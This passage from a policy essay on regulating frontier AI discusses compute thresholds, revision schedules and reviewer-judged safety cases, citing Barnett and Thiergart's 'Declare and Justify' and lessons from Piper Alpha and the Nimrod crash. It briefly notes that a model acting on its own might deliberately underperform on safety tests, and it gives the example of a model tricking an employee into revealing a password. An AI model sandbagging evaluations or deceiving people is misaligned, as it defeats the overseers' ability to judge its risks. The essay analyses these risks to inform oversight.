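A regulator would often struggle to prove a company's purpose. The company could say that it trained two smaller models because they were cheaper to run, which might well be true. A broad clause also removes some of the predictability that made the numerical threshold attractive. A sensible compromise would let the regulator apply the rule to a model in future but not fine the company for having misread a vague clause.

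Scheduled revisions can correct a threshold that erodes as training methods improve. The June federal draft would have barred states for three years from passing new laws on how companies build AI models. Fiefia, criticising a similar clause, called three years "a lifetime in AI". If training methods kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a model that needed 10^26 operations at the start of that period would need about 4 × 10^24 at the end.

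Revisions to the supercomputer limits went wrong partly because officials relied on industry forecasts and couldn't change the unit of measurement without Congress. A better revision schedule would let the regulator change the measure as well as the level, and require it to publish its evidence.

### Arguing that a model is safe

All these designs still rely on a score. A regulator could instead require the developer to write an argument that its model is safe, and have a reviewer decide whether the argument is good enough. The reviewer would then have to ask why a low score should count as evidence of safety.

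Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, and that outside experts review them. For a model that already exists, they identify three main assumptions:

1. The developer has considered every important way the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous task either.
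3. The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

The second assumption is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't attack a power company because it can't solve a set of hacking puzzles. The argument holds only if the attack requires the ability to solve such puzzles. If the model could instead trick an employee into revealing a password, its low score would be very weak evidence that it can't carry out the attack.

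Forecasting what a later model will be able to do requires more assumptions, including that a warning sign will appear well before the danger. Suppose a developer tests its models each time training compute quadruples, and the dangerous ability needs three times as much compute as the warning sign. If the warning sign appeared just after one test, the model would already be dangerous by the next. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can yet predict how large the gap between warning sign and danger will be, or whether there will be one.

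They think developers may be able to justify some of these assumptions when the danger is misuse by people, because experts can study what attackers know and give testers better access to the model than attackers would have. They see no clear way to justify them when the danger is a model acting on its own, since it might find methods no human has considered or deliberately do badly on tests. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative beyond the settings of the test.

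Other industries have used written safety arguments, usually called *safety cases*, for decades. Britain introduced them for offshore oil installations in 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the other reforms that followed the disaster.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, and an outside company had served as independent adviser. An official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

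Supporters of thresholds can argue that developers can influence a reviewer's judgement more easily than a fixed threshold. The few experts qualified to review an AI safety case may hope to work for the developer or need its permission to publish. Judgement is also harder to enforce. A court can see the breach if a law requires safeguards for models that score 50 or more on a test and a developer has none for a model that scores 60. But when a reviewer rejects a 300-page safety case as inadequate, the developer can find other experts who disagree, and the judge has to choose between them.

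This is a strong objection to replacing every threshold with a reviewer's opinion, but a weaker one to using both, because thresholds already depend on judgement about which test to use and what the score means. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, if OpenAI had been required to declare its assumptions, it would have had to explain why a set of computing tasks was a good test of autonomy, and a reviewer could have challenged the explanation before the release. A regulator could use training compute to decide who must submit an argument, then have a reviewer judge it and require the reviewer to publish any dissent.

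The regulator would still have to decide what happens when an argument fails. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that the law could forbid further development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They say nobody can yet justify those assumptions for models that might act on their own, so a strict reviewer might have to stop the most advanced work immediately. That reviewer would face enormous pressure to accept a weak argument, and would need more independence than any AI evaluator now has.
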